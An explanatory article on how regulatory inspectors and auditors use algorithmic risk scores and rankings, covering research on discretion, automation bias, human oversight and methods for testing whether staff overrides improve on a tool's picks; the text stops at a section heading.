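# How regulatory and enforcement staff use AI decision tools

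## What regulatory staff decide and what the tools give them

Regulatory staff are the public employees who decide whom to inspect, audit, investigate, license or sanction, or who prepare those decisions. They include restaurant inspectors, tax auditors, factory inspectors and the officials who decide whether imported food may enter a country. These staff have long used aids such as paper checklists, points tables and files of firms with bad records. Over the past fifteen years or so, agencies have added software that uses past cases to estimate which sites are likely to break the rules, and more recently software that reads documents and writes drafts. A decision-support tool is software of this sort that gives a score, ranking, recommendation or draft to a person who makes the final decision.

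How much a tool can change depends on which decision it touches, and a single case contains several.

### One case from target to sanction

Restaurant inspection in King County, which includes Seattle, is a good case to follow because the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho worked with the county's health department and published the details. *Equity in the Bureaucracy* (Ho, 2017) describes a food-safety programme with 34 frontline inspectors, each covering an area of the county.

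Regulatory staff first have to choose what to inspect. In King County, most of these choices follow a schedule, and a typical full-service restaurant gets two routine inspections and one educational visit a year. Complaints add to the list, and staff have to sort those too. During an E. coli outbreak linked to the Chipotle chain, the department's intake nurse took about 150 calls, and fewer than fifteen callers had symptoms consistent with the infection.

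Agencies that cannot visit every site have to choose more actively which ones to inspect. One is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law. OSHA counted 30,273 federal inspections in fiscal year 2025. A complaint, injury, death or referral set off 16,311 of them, which the agency calls unprogrammed. The other 13,962 were programmed, meaning the agency sent inspectors to industries with a known hazard such as silica dust or heat. A tool that ranks workplaces is mainly relevant to programmed inspections, which made up a little under half of the total.

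On site, the inspector decides where to look and what to ask. Norway's labour inspectorate has tried a tool to help with this. In *Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning*, Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues gave seven inspectors a tablet program that builds a checklist for each visit. The inspector enters the municipality and the industry. The program then searches records of nearly 60,000 past inspections for items that inspectors used at similar workplaces and that have a high estimated probability of revealing a violation. As the inspector records answers, the program recalculates the probabilities and proposes extra items, noting which earlier answer did most to prompt each one. The inspector can accept or decline them.

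The seven inspectors made 69 visits with the program and 171 with paper checklists. In hotels and restaurants, they found 9.0 violations per visit with the program and 7.5 without it; in construction, it made no detectable difference. The overall averages, 6.0 with the program and 3.7 without, overstate its effect because the inspectors used it more in hotels and restaurants, where violations are common anyway. The inspectors had also volunteered and picked which businesses to visit, so even the gain in hotels and restaurants may be partly due to which businesses they chose.

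After looking, inspectors judge what they saw. Ho recounts that two Seattle inspectors watched the same restaurant prepare Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether this was a violation. An inspector who sees a violation may still coach the cook instead of writing it up.

The choice of sanction in King County looks almost mechanical by comparison. Each violation carries between 2 and 25 points. A total of 35 points for critical violations leads to a return visit within 30 days, and 90 points closes the restaurant immediately. But an inspector who leaves a 25-point item off the form may also have decided whether there is a return visit. Software can prepare the paperwork at this stage. In Norway, the case-management system turns the completed checklist into a draft inspection report.

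### What appears on the screen

Staff rarely see the model behind a tool. They see its output, which comes in roughly four forms.

A risk score is an estimate of how likely a case is to involve a violation or harm. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration use these scores to screen imports, which total more than 32 million products a year according to HHS, the FDA's parent department. HHS says the scoring system, PREDICT, uses information including the product, its country of origin, laboratory results and the compliance history of the firms involved. According to the FDA, rules produce a raw score for each product line in a shipment, and the software converts it to a percentile and compares that with a threshold that varies by type of import. The tool recommends holding the product for further review if it scores above the threshold and letting it through otherwise. The reviewer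 then agrees or disagrees, and can let the product proceed, ask the importer for more information, or have colleagues examine or sample it.

Decision authority is the formal right to make the final choice, which may rest with staff, managers or a rule. For example, a food inspector who is allowed to close a kitchen without asking a supervisor has decision authority over the closure. An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, as when an inspector visits a bakery that the software advised leaving until next year.

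FDA slides on PREDICT list more automatic "May Proceed" decisions as one of its aims. These decisions release low-risk import lines immediately, without human review, and leave reviewers more time for the rest, which they see with scores and the reasons for them. When a line is released automatically, a rule determines the outcome, so the software is not decision support in the strict sense. The cut-off for automatic release therefore affects how many lines reviewers see.

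A ranked list lets staff start with the worst cases. Britain's food regulator built a prototype for local councils, which carry out hygiene inspections. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* entry in a government register of algorithms, a council's food officers would see a table or map of businesses awaiting their first inspection, with each business's predicted hygiene rating from 0 to 5 and its probability of being compliant. The officers were to combine these predictions with what they knew of the area, and the agency told councils never to rely on the tool alone. The entry also identifies a risk that inspectors who have seen a poor predicted rating may expect a dirty kitchen before they arrive. A tool meant only for choosing which businesses to inspect would then also affect how inspectors judge them. The agency later decided not to put the tool into live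 use, citing "multiple reasons and competing priorities", so the entry is better evidence of what the designers intended than of what officers did.

When cases are assigned automatically, a file may arrive in a staff member's queue with no visible score or ranking. Law Insider's *automated allocation system definition* includes one legal definition that describes an algorithm for "randomised allocation of cases", which may use machine learning to make better use of resources. Random allocation stops officials from choosing whom they deal with, but it also gives them no recommendation to dispute. An auditor who doubts that a file deserves attention can only hand it back or close it early.

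The last form is text, such as the summaries, answers and drafts that a language-model assistant writes for staff after reading documents. Ready-made wording is older than language models. King County's inspectors picked stock comments from a drop-down menu on their tablets. One inspector told Ho's team that her partner on a joint visit wanted to use these "canned comments", but she preferred to write her own in simpler words because the restaurant's staff spoke English as a second language. Text is harder to check than a score. An officer can reject a recommendation to hold a shipment in one step, but has to go back to the documents to find out whether a summary omits an important fact, because an incomplete summary looks much like a complete one.

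### Too many sites for too few inspectors

Agencies want these tools mostly because they cannot visit everyone they regulate. The latest annual count by the American trade union federation AFL-CIO lists 618 federal and 1,033 state workplace safety inspectors for 12 million workplaces (Gaulin, 2026, *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows*). At that level, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit each workplace under its jurisdiction once. In West Virginia, six federal inspectors cover roughly 60,000 workplaces (Barab, 2026, *Next OSHA Inspection*).

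The gap has been widening. Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026) reports that the Labor Department's inspector general counted 846 OSHA inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025. The union federation's lower number may not cover exactly the same posts. Between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, OSHA's unprogrammed inspections fell by about 7 percent, while its programmed inspections, which the agency initiates itself and could target using a ranking, fell by about 19 percent. Mehta (2026) reports that the administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 projected only 24,929 inspections.

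Other regulators also have more to inspect than their staff can cover. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2016 that the FDA physically examined about 1 percent of imported food a year. Norway's labour inspectorate supervises more than 220,000 enterprises, according to EU-OSHA's *Norwegian Labour Inspectorate's risk-based-strategy* (2024). In Britain, a surge of newly registered food businesses after the pandemic left councils with a growing backlog of first inspections.

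When an agency can visit only one site in two hundred, its choice of site matters a good deal. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel report on tens of thousands of workplaces in 28 states, where they found that an OSHA inspection reduced injuries by 9 percent. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same inspection budget if it had used machine learning to choose its targets. OSHA tends to favour workplaces with high past injury rates, whereas the researchers used models to identify workplaces likely to have many injuries now, or likely to improve most after a visit. Targeting either group gave a similar gain, at most about 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade. The calculation assumes that inspectors would have gone to the workplaces the models selected.

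Concern about discretion is another motive, besides scarcity. The Food Standards Agency also complained that every council sorted its backlog in its own way, and hoped for a standard method.

### Why inspectors have discretion and how much they differ

Discretion is a staff member's freedom to choose among lawful courses of action. An inspector who finds a refrigerator slightly too warm uses discretion when she explains the problem to the cook instead of writing a citation.

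Rules leave inspectors this discretion partly because no one can foresee every situation in a kitchen. The FDA's model food code is nearly 800 pages long, but food science keeps changing, and the inspector still has to decide how dangerous a particular egg sauce is. Discretion also lets inspectors use their skill. Ho describes Ray Solis, a King County inspector with 18 years in the job, who routinely asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart. A slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak a year earlier. Inspectors who want the same result can also choose opposite ways to get it. Faced with many violations and an owner who speaks little English, one may cite only the most dangerous so that the owner understands, while another cites everything because they think only a return visit will bring change.

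Differences between inspectors are hard to measure, since an inspector who looks strict may just have worse restaurants. The two explanations can be told apart in King County because the department moves its inspectors to new areas every few years, so different people score the same kitchens. Ho used 58,594 routine inspections of 4,930 restaurants from 2007 to 2014. His statistical model separates the restaurant's own record from the inspector's general strictness, and both from any extra strictness the inspector applies to restaurants serving Asian food.

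Inspectors differed in how strict they were overall and in how strict they were with Asian restaurants. One gave an average of 13.8 critical points to restaurants where colleagues had given 11.5. Some were lenient in general but hard on Asian restaurants, and others were the reverse. Ho cautions that the data do not show whether the inspectors who were stricter with Asian restaurants were biased against them or the more lenient ones were favouring them.

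The differences also made scores hard to predict. When the same inspector returned, ten extra points in one year predicted about three extra points the next. When the inspector changed, they predicted only about two, and for Asian restaurants the link between one year's score and the next was no longer statistically detectable. Any tool trained on past inspections therefore learns partly about the inspectors who did them. Chicago's model for predicting critical violations, which the city tested in 2014, included the assigned inspector among its inputs.

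An experiment compared inspectors more directly. Half of King County's inspectors, chosen at random, spent one day a week for sixteen weeks visiting restaurants in pairs and scoring them separately. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, reports that the pairs disagreed 60 percent of the time although they were looking at identical conditions. That often-repeated figure counts every joint visit on which the two inspectors differed on at least one of the form's some fifty items. Their total scores were close, with one inspector's score accounting for about 85 percent of the variation in the other's, but a single item can decide whether a restaurant gets a return visit.

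The inspectors also discussed their disagreements in weekly meetings and trained on the items that had caused them. When they inspected separately, they recorded 17 to 19 percent more violations than the comparison group. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously cited few violations, so citation rates became more alike across the staff. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that substantial differences remained. An agency that wants a tool chiefly for consistency might compare it with this alternative, which needed no prediction software.

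### Good and bad ways of following a tool

Inspectors who already differ this much will also differ in how they use a tool. Researchers have named the main patterns, and a café with a low risk score can illustrate most of them.

Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. An inspector does this if she puts off visiting a clean café that the tool scored as low risk, but goes straight to another low-scoring café after a credible report of rats. Automation bias means following a tool's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. The inspector would show this bias if she had the report of rats but still put off the second visit because of the low score.

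Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is better than their own judgement. For example, an inspector might discard a computer-generated list that would lead him to more violations than his own picks would. The Food Standards Agency's register entry lists both over-reliance and under-reliance among the risks of its prototype. The agency's main safeguard was written guidance on using the tool.

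Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. For example, an inspector who distrusts noodle shops might act on every high score for a noodle shop but find reasons to doubt the same score for a steakhouse. No single visit would reveal the bias, because the tool did advise inspecting the noodle shop. The pattern appears only across many cases, and even then only partly, because nobody learns what was in the steakhouse kitchens he skipped. Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels.

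## Four views of how staff and tools should share decisions

An agency that gives its inspectors a risk score must also decide how free they are to ignore it. Researchers give four main answers. Some want staff to keep the final decision, because staff see facts and weigh aims that the tool leaves out. Others want to limit staff discretion, because they think the tool predicts better than staff do and that overriding it loses this benefit. The policy scholar Ben Green argues that people cannot reliably correct tools, so an agency should have to justify a tool before using it. A fourth group thinks these arguments focus too much on individuals, because workloads, targets and fear of blame largely determine how staff use a tool.

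The four views can overlap. A manager might believe both that inspectors waste good forecasts and that their visit quotas are the cause. The arguments are older than the tools, and start with research on how police officers, teachers and benefit officials made decisions when they still worked on paper.

### Lipsky on why staff have discretion

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky supplied much of the vocabulary. Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, described police officers, teachers and lower-court judges who had too little time and information, worked under threat or challenge, and faced contradictory expectations. They coped by taking shortcuts. Judges in crowded courts, for instance, decided on bail and sentences without knowing the defendant's background.

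Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that shortcuts like these add up to the policy that citizens get, whatever the legislature intended. In an example close to regulation, US civil-rights compliance officers had so many duties and so few resources that they set their own priorities. Writing more rules does not necessarily prevent this. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could be expected to follow only the most basic ones.

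Lipsky gives three reasons why agencies cannot simply remove this discretion. Some situations are too complicated to write instructions for, such as a police officer's encounter with a hostile stranger. Others call for a response to a particular person, and the public wants compassion from officials as well as impartiality. Discretion also gives staff self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the official can help them, so both see the service as more legitimate. Lipsky thought Americans were "not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines.

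He did not think staff generally used their discretion well. At best they found fair ways of handling people in bulk, and at worst they fell into favouritism and stereotyping. Critics of discretion can therefore draw on his book as much as defenders can.

Lipsky wrote mostly about officials whose clients were poor and had nowhere else to go. A restaurant owner cannot choose her inspector either, but she may be able to afford a lawyer. Still, inspectors also have too many cases and little supervision in the field, the conditions that matter most to his theory.

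### Bovens and Zouridis on discretion moving to designers

The Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) studied what happened to this discretion when offices bought computers, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. In their account, the officials who once awarded student grants could give a woman less than a man on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

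From the mid-1960s, computers stored the records and printed the decisions. Printed decisions needed standard wording, which required fixed categories, and those categories determined what information officials had to collect. Automating the last step therefore led the agency to standardise the earlier ones. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected. Later, students began entering the data themselves, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too.

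Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Their main point is that by the last stage, discretion had moved to the designers, who had to decide what a vague legal term meant and whose answer then applied to every case. For example, the designers of the grants system turned the rules on travel expenses into a formula that an administrative court rejected.

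The two scholars limited their claim to large offices that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases. It fits restaurant inspections poorly, since someone still has to look inside the refrigerator, but it fits the choice of whom to inspect much better. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report that computers decided about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that Dutch citizens submitted each year, while preset fraud-risk rules sent the rest to officials. Officials still used their judgement on small and medium-sized businesses, but an algorithm selected which of those cases they saw.

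### The case for leaving the decision with staff

People who want staff to keep the decision begin by arguing that a tool can use only the data someone has entered. An inspector may also know that a bakery changed hands last week, or that a manager who sounds cooperative on the telephone has hidden problems before.

Staff also weigh aims that a ranking leaves out. A tool that predicts violations sorts sites by that prediction alone, but agencies usually also want to answer complaints, teach new owners and keep some presence in every district. An inspector who passes over a high-scoring café to help a first-time owner is pursuing one of these other aims, not making a forecasting mistake.

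The two kinds of override need different tests. If staff depart from the tool because they know extra facts, the sites they choose should have more violations than the sites they pass over. If they do so to serve another aim, the hit rate may fall while the agency gains something else, and a sensible choice will look like an error in a study that counts only violations. But an agency could excuse any bad override by citing an aim that nobody measured, so an agency that relies on this defence should name the aim beforehand and check whether the overrides served it.

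Another argument concerns justice. Until 1990, a Dutch driver who convincingly showed that a traffic sign had been missing could get a lower fine from the public prosecutor. Bovens and Zouridis report that a new system of cameras and fixed penalties ended this, a problem they call digital rigidity. They argue that treating everyone identically can also be arbitrary if it ignores facts that ought to matter. Their remedies include hardship clauses, which let citizens bring unusual circumstances to an official's attention. These clauses require someone with the power to make exceptions, but that person need not handle every routine case.

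If this view is right, staff should override the tool most often when they have learned something it could not use, for example from a telephone complaint. Staff working with the tool should do better than either would alone, but this advantage should shrink when the agency starts recording facts that only staff used to know.

### The case for narrower discretion

Critics of discretion can accept that staff have facts the tool lacks, but they doubt that staff use those facts well enough to make up for rejecting some of the tool's good advice.

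Suppose a tool lists 100 restaurants, 40 of which have serious violations. An inspector replaces 30 restaurants on the list with 30 of her own choosing. If 12 of the restaurants she dropped have serious violations and 15 of those she added do, she has improved the list. If only 9 of those she added do, the agency finds three fewer restaurants with serious violations. She will remember the 9 she found but won't learn about the 12 she missed, because she didn't visit them. So she may not be able to tell from experience alone whether her overrides help.

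Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) take this position in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*. They studied a pilot in which better predictions did not lead an inspections department to make better decisions. They concluded that an organisation has to consider not only the algorithm but also who holds decision authority and how it manages that authority.

An agency can restrict overrides without abolishing them. It can ask for a written reason, require a supervisor's approval or limit how many sites an inspector may swap. It can also build its other aims into the list, for example by reserving one visit in ten for new businesses. Inspectors would then have fewer legitimate reasons to depart from the list.

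Fairness is also part of the case, since two restaurants with the same record should be treated the same whichever inspector they get. Bovens and Zouridis write that an expert system, which is software that applies written rules to a case, will not look out of the window to see whether the student came by car. They cite Dutch research which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when such systems supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the system supported only part of it, because civil servants then relied on it too heavily. They suggest, on this evidence, that an office where people approve a computer's proposals may be worse than both the old street-level office and the fully automated one. If so, a decision-support tool may be a poor compromise, although the systems studied applied legal rules and did not estimate risks.

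Limiting overrides can also lead staff to use their discretion in less visible ways. Zouridis and colleagues note that officials whose decisions were handed to a computer could still adjust the data they entered to get the outcome they wanted. They also cite research on inspectorates where inspectors who lost leeway to information technology acted strategically to protect what remained. For example, an inspector who has to visit the top-ranked café can still spend only ten minutes there. Hit rates should rise along with recorded compliance if narrowing discretion works as its supporters expect. If only recorded compliance rises, inspectors have probably found a way round the rule.

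### Green's case against relying on human review

Human oversight is a legal or organisational requirement that a person can understand, check and reverse a tool's output. Doubts about whether people can do this date back to flight simulator experiments. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people carry out a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. There were 80 student volunteers, half of them with the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the volunteers without it, who had to read the instruments themselves, did better.

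This line of research distinguishes two errors. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a tax auditor overlooks an invented expense that the software did not highlight. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's advice despite contradictory information, as when the auditor pursues a flagged deduction that a receipt in the file already explains.

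*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares how people respond to the same events with and without an aid. Having the aid caused omission errors that general complacency could not explain. When the aid did not fail, however, people who had it did modestly better. The value of such an aid therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose it raises correct responses by 2 percentage points when it works and lowers them by 30 when it fails. If all events matter equally, it does more harm than good once it fails on more than one event in sixteen.

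Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also compared two-person crews with people working alone and found both equally prone to omission and commission errors, so an agency that adds a second reviewer may gain less than it hopes. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

These experiments apply only partly to regulators. A volunteer in a simulator could check the aid against instruments, but a case analyst may have no independent measure to compare with a risk score. The analyst usually has more time, though, and may know the firm. The experiments show that a good aid can make people less watchful, but an agency cannot use them to predict how many errors its own staff will miss.

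In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight. These policies rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the available evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. He argues that requiring human review therefore leaves a faulty tool's faults in place while making the tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who made the final decision, even though they chose the tool and she had little chance of spotting the error.

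Green proposes to move the main check from the employee to the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. A council that wanted to rank restaurants would have to show that officers who are supposed to catch bad rankings do catch them, rather than simply declare that an officer makes the final decision.

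The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes a warning, from an opinion piece Green co-wrote, against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement "as an antidote to algorithmic harms". Lack of time is part of the difficulty. In a comment reproduced in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green observes that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

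Green and the critics of discretion both doubt that staff improve much on a tool's output. The critics see this as a reason for staff to follow a good ranking more closely, while Green sees it as a reason to be more careful about introducing one, because nobody will catch its mistakes later.

One objection is that an unreliable check can still be useful. A reviewer who catches one serious error in five does some good, provided she does not introduce as many errors of her own. Green's scheme would allow her review if the agency could show this. A harder problem is that existing human practices do not need public approval, including the habits that made King County's inspectors disagree with each other. A demanding approval process for tools could therefore leave worse human decisions in place. The same burden of proof may also not suit every tool, since a bad ranking of cafés wastes some visits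 and delays others, while a bad score in immigration detention can deprive someone of their freedom.

If Green is right, reviewers' overrides will have little to do with the tool's mistakes, and agencies will use the presence of a reviewer to defend tools they have not tested well.

### The case that targets, blame and management matter most

The last view also has roots in Lipsky, specifically his writing about working conditions. Lipsky cites the sociologist Eliot Freidson, who reviewed studies of doctors and concluded that their immediate work environment explained important parts of their performance much better than their training did. Similarly, Lipsky thought that officials' backgrounds might influence their biases, but that a convincing explanation of those biases had to start with the job.

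Deciding what an agency counts is a large part of that job. Lipsky describes a study by the sociologist Peter Blau of an employment office that began to judge its counsellors by how many people they placed in work. The counsellors shifted their effort to the clients who were easiest to place. Housing inspectors can likewise visit more premises by shortening their visits and lowering their standards. Police officers can reduce the figures for serious crime by recording burglaries as larcenies.

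An office that adopts a ranked list already has measures like these. Suppose the list puts a large chemical plant first, and the inspector's target is five visits a week. The plant would take three days, so she visits small workshops instead. She may have no opinion about the algorithm, though an observer might call her choice algorithm aversion. If her manager counted serious hazards instead of visits, she might go to the plant.

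Blame can have a similar effect. An inspector who follows a high score and finds nothing has lost only a morning, but if she overrides it and customers later fall ill, her decision to ignore the warning will be on file. She therefore has good reason to act on high scores even when she doubts them, which would look like automation bias to an observer. Overriding a low score is safer for her, because inspectors rarely lose their jobs over an unnecessary visit. If this account is right, staff will tend to make whichever choice is easier to defend afterwards.

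*Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* criticises Lipsky for concentrating on front-line discretion and leaving out that of senior managers. It argues from a qualitative study that senior managers' choices help create the confused policies and inadequate resources that front-line staff have to cope with. When inspectors ignore a tool, part of the reason may be that their agency gave them no time to use it.

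If organisation matters most, how staff use a tool should change when targets, workloads or rules about blame change, even if the staff and the software stay the same. Telling staff about their biases should have much less effect.

Two findings count against the strongest form of this view. King County's inspectors differed in strictness although they worked for one department under the same rules, so individual differences evidently mattered. Holding people accountable may not be enough either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on how they used automation. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

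### Where the views part

Narrowing staff's discretion gains little if they already follow forecasts that are better than their own, so the basic factual question is whether they do. A low rate of agreement with the tool does not by itself show a problem, since staff might be rejecting its worst advice. Researchers need to compare the cases staff chose with those they passed over. Selective labels make this difficult, because outcomes are often known only for the chosen cases.

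The case for staff control depends on staff knowing things the data leave out. Even if they do, critics of discretion can reply that the agency should record the missing facts and add them to the tool, though this is easier for a change of ownership than for the smell of a kitchen.

Staff who have information the tool lacks may still miss its errors. An inspector with excellent local knowledge, for example, may not notice that the software has mixed up two businesses with similar names. Green's argument depends mainly on whether staff can catch such errors. To test this, researchers need cases in which the tool is known to be wrong, so they can see whether staff override it more often in those cases.

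Staff may also follow a tool's advice routinely (general deference) or only when they like it (selective adherence). General deference leaves the tool's mistakes uncorrected for everyone they affect, while selective adherence makes them fall hardest on people whom staff already suspect. Asking inspectors to explain each override may discourage careless overrides, but it will not reveal an inspector who accepts bad advice because it matches a prejudice.

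The remaining dispute is over what changes behaviour. Depending on the view, an agency might give staff better information, restrict their overrides, test the tool before adoption, or alter targets and workloads. If an agency introduces a tool, a training course and a new quota in the same month, it cannot tell which of them changed behaviour. It would have to introduce them one at a time or in different offices.

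## How researchers measure whether staff use a tool well

An agency can easily count how often its staff override a tool, but the count does not show whether the overrides were right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm overrode it about as often as judges whose overrides made things worse.

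A high agreement rate does not show that staff use a tool well, because they would often have made the same decision without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk tool's bail recommendation in a random half of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 76 percent of cases when the judge had seen it and in 70 percent when the judge had not. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the tool, and the extra agreement did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate.

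### The override-value test

An inspector's overrides add value only if the sites she chooses instead are more likely to have violations than the recommended sites she declined.

Here is an invented example. An agency has 100 inspection slots, and 30 percent of the tool's 100 picks have violations. Staff follow 50 of the picks, which have a hit rate of 38 percent, and find 19 violations. They decline the other 50, which would have had a hit rate of 22 percent and produced 11. They then fill those 50 slots with their own choices. If 26 percent of these have violations, staff find 13 there and 32 in total, so discretion helped. If only 16 percent do, they find 8 there and 27 in total, so discretion hurt. The gain or loss is the number of swapped visits multiplied by the difference between the two hit rates:

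50 × (0.26 − 0.22) = +2, or 50 × (0.16 − 0.22) = −3.

The agency's own records would make even the good overrides look bad. Where staff overrode the tool, their hit rate was 26 percent, which should be compared with the 22 percent they would have had at the sites they declined. The records do not contain that 22 percent. They would show only the 26 percent and the 38 percent hit rate where staff followed the tool, having kept its best picks. A manager who compared those two rates might conclude that staff should follow the tool more.

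The number of visits also has to be the same on both sides. An inspector who makes 20 visits instead of 50 can choose only the most obvious cases, and her hit rate will rise even if she predicts no better than before. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge differs from the algorithm only in preferring to release fewer people, the two will perform equally well.

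When the number of decisions can vary, researchers have to say how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. In the Dane County trial, the evidence favoured the judge over the tool alone only if an unnecessary demand for cash bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that led to a new arrest. At lower weights, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not tell which was better.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

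Suppose staff in the invented agency would find 25 violations without the tool, and the tool alone would find 30. Staff using the tool find 27, because their overrides cause them to miss more violations than they add.

Comparing the tool alone with staff alone (30 against 25) shows which predicts better. Comparing staff who use the tool to staff who don't (27 against 25) shows whether introducing it helped. Comparing staff who use the tool to the tool alone (27 against 30) shows whether their overrides helped, which is the override-value test again. In this agency, staff did better with the tool than without it, but their overrides made the tool's list worse. Reporting only one of these results can make the office look like a success or a failure.

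An agency deciding whether to introduce a tool mainly needs to know how staff perform with and without it. One considering restricting overrides needs to compare staff using the tool with the tool alone. Defenders and critics of discretion also disagree about which of these performs better. Yet most research has evaluated algorithms in isolation, as if they replaced staff, according to *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026).

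### Selective labels

Selective labels affect all three comparisons. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have returned for trial.

When staff and a tool disagree about whether to act, outcome data exist only for the cases where staff acted. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a small-loans company that wanted to compare software with its loan officers. He could look up whether borrowers repaid loans that the officers had made and the software would have refused, but when the officers had refused someone the software would have lent to, there was no loan to track. An inspectorate similarly lacks results for sites that the tool would have added to the inspection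 list but staff left off.

Researchers might try to estimate what an inspection would have found at an unvisited site by using similar sites that staff did visit. But staff may have had a reason for choosing between them. Suppose two bakeries have identical records and an inspector visits only the one that smells of drains. Her findings there will probably make the other bakery look worse than it is, and adjusting for past violations won't correct this because the smell isn't in the data.

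Without such guesses, the range of possible answers can be very wide. In the worked example, if nobody knows anything about the 50 declined sites, their hit rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The overrides, which found 13 violations, could then have found anywhere from 13 more than the declined sites would have yielded to 37 fewer. Angelova and colleagues did the same with their bail data and found that anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of judges might have done worse than the algorithm.

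The researchers got a narrower answer because the court assigned defendants to judges roughly at random. Lenient judges released many people whom strict judges would have detained, so the researchers could use those people's behaviour to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. This method is harder to use where each inspector keeps her own district.

A regulator's data may also cover very little of what it regulates. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked with researchers on a model to predict severe violations of hazardous-waste rules. According to *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, the model's data represented about 2 percent of sites. The researchers estimated that the model would raise the hit rate by 46 percent. They could not tell whether this would hold for the other 98 percent of sites, so they ran a field test.

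### Asking staff for their own ranking first

Researchers can find out what staff would have done without a tool by asking them before they see it. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of Boston's restaurant inspectors in early 2016, which covered four periods of about two weeks each. At the start of each period, the inspectors ranked the restaurants in their area by how soon they thought each one should be inspected. They then received a list that mixed their own top fifteen with the top fifteen from each of two algorithms, in random order. The researchers could see what the inspectors would have chosen, which recommendations they followed, and what they found at the restaurants each source had picked.

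However, the researchers could not make inspectors visit every restaurant chosen for the experiment. Inspectors visited 61 percent of the restaurants from their own rankings but only 31 or 32 percent of those from the algorithms, so the selective labels problem arose again within the experiment. If inspectors skipped the algorithms' picks that they knew to be clean, the algorithms would look better than they were. The researchers checked whether inspectors had visited mainly the algorithms' highest-ranked picks and found only small differences, but this check cannot show what an inspector knew about a particular kitchen.

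A written ranking may also differ from what staff do in a normal week. Boston encourages its inspectors to group visits that are close together, but an inspector ranking restaurants by urgency may ignore travel.

### Giving tool and staff half the slots each

An agency can also let staff choose half the sites and the tool choose the other half, then compare the hit rates. The EPA's field test worked this way, according to a seminar abstract posted by Bay Area Science. Inspectors visit both halves, so the agency gets outcomes for sites its staff would not have chosen.

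This design compares the tool's choices with those of staff, but staff never override the tool, so it cannot show how they would use a ranking they were free to ignore. The comparison can also go wrong if staff do not complete both halves. In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of the audits in the annual programme and the rest were selected by a risk score. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports that the audits selected by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those the inspectors chose. Inspectors may also search a site less thoroughly if they think a computer picked it, unless the agency hides how it was chosen.

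Each side in such a trial fills only half the slots, so its list includes only its strongest candidates. A tool that does well with its best 50 sites might do much worse with its next 50, so an agency should be careful about handing it the whole programme based on the trial's results.

### Randomising access to the tool

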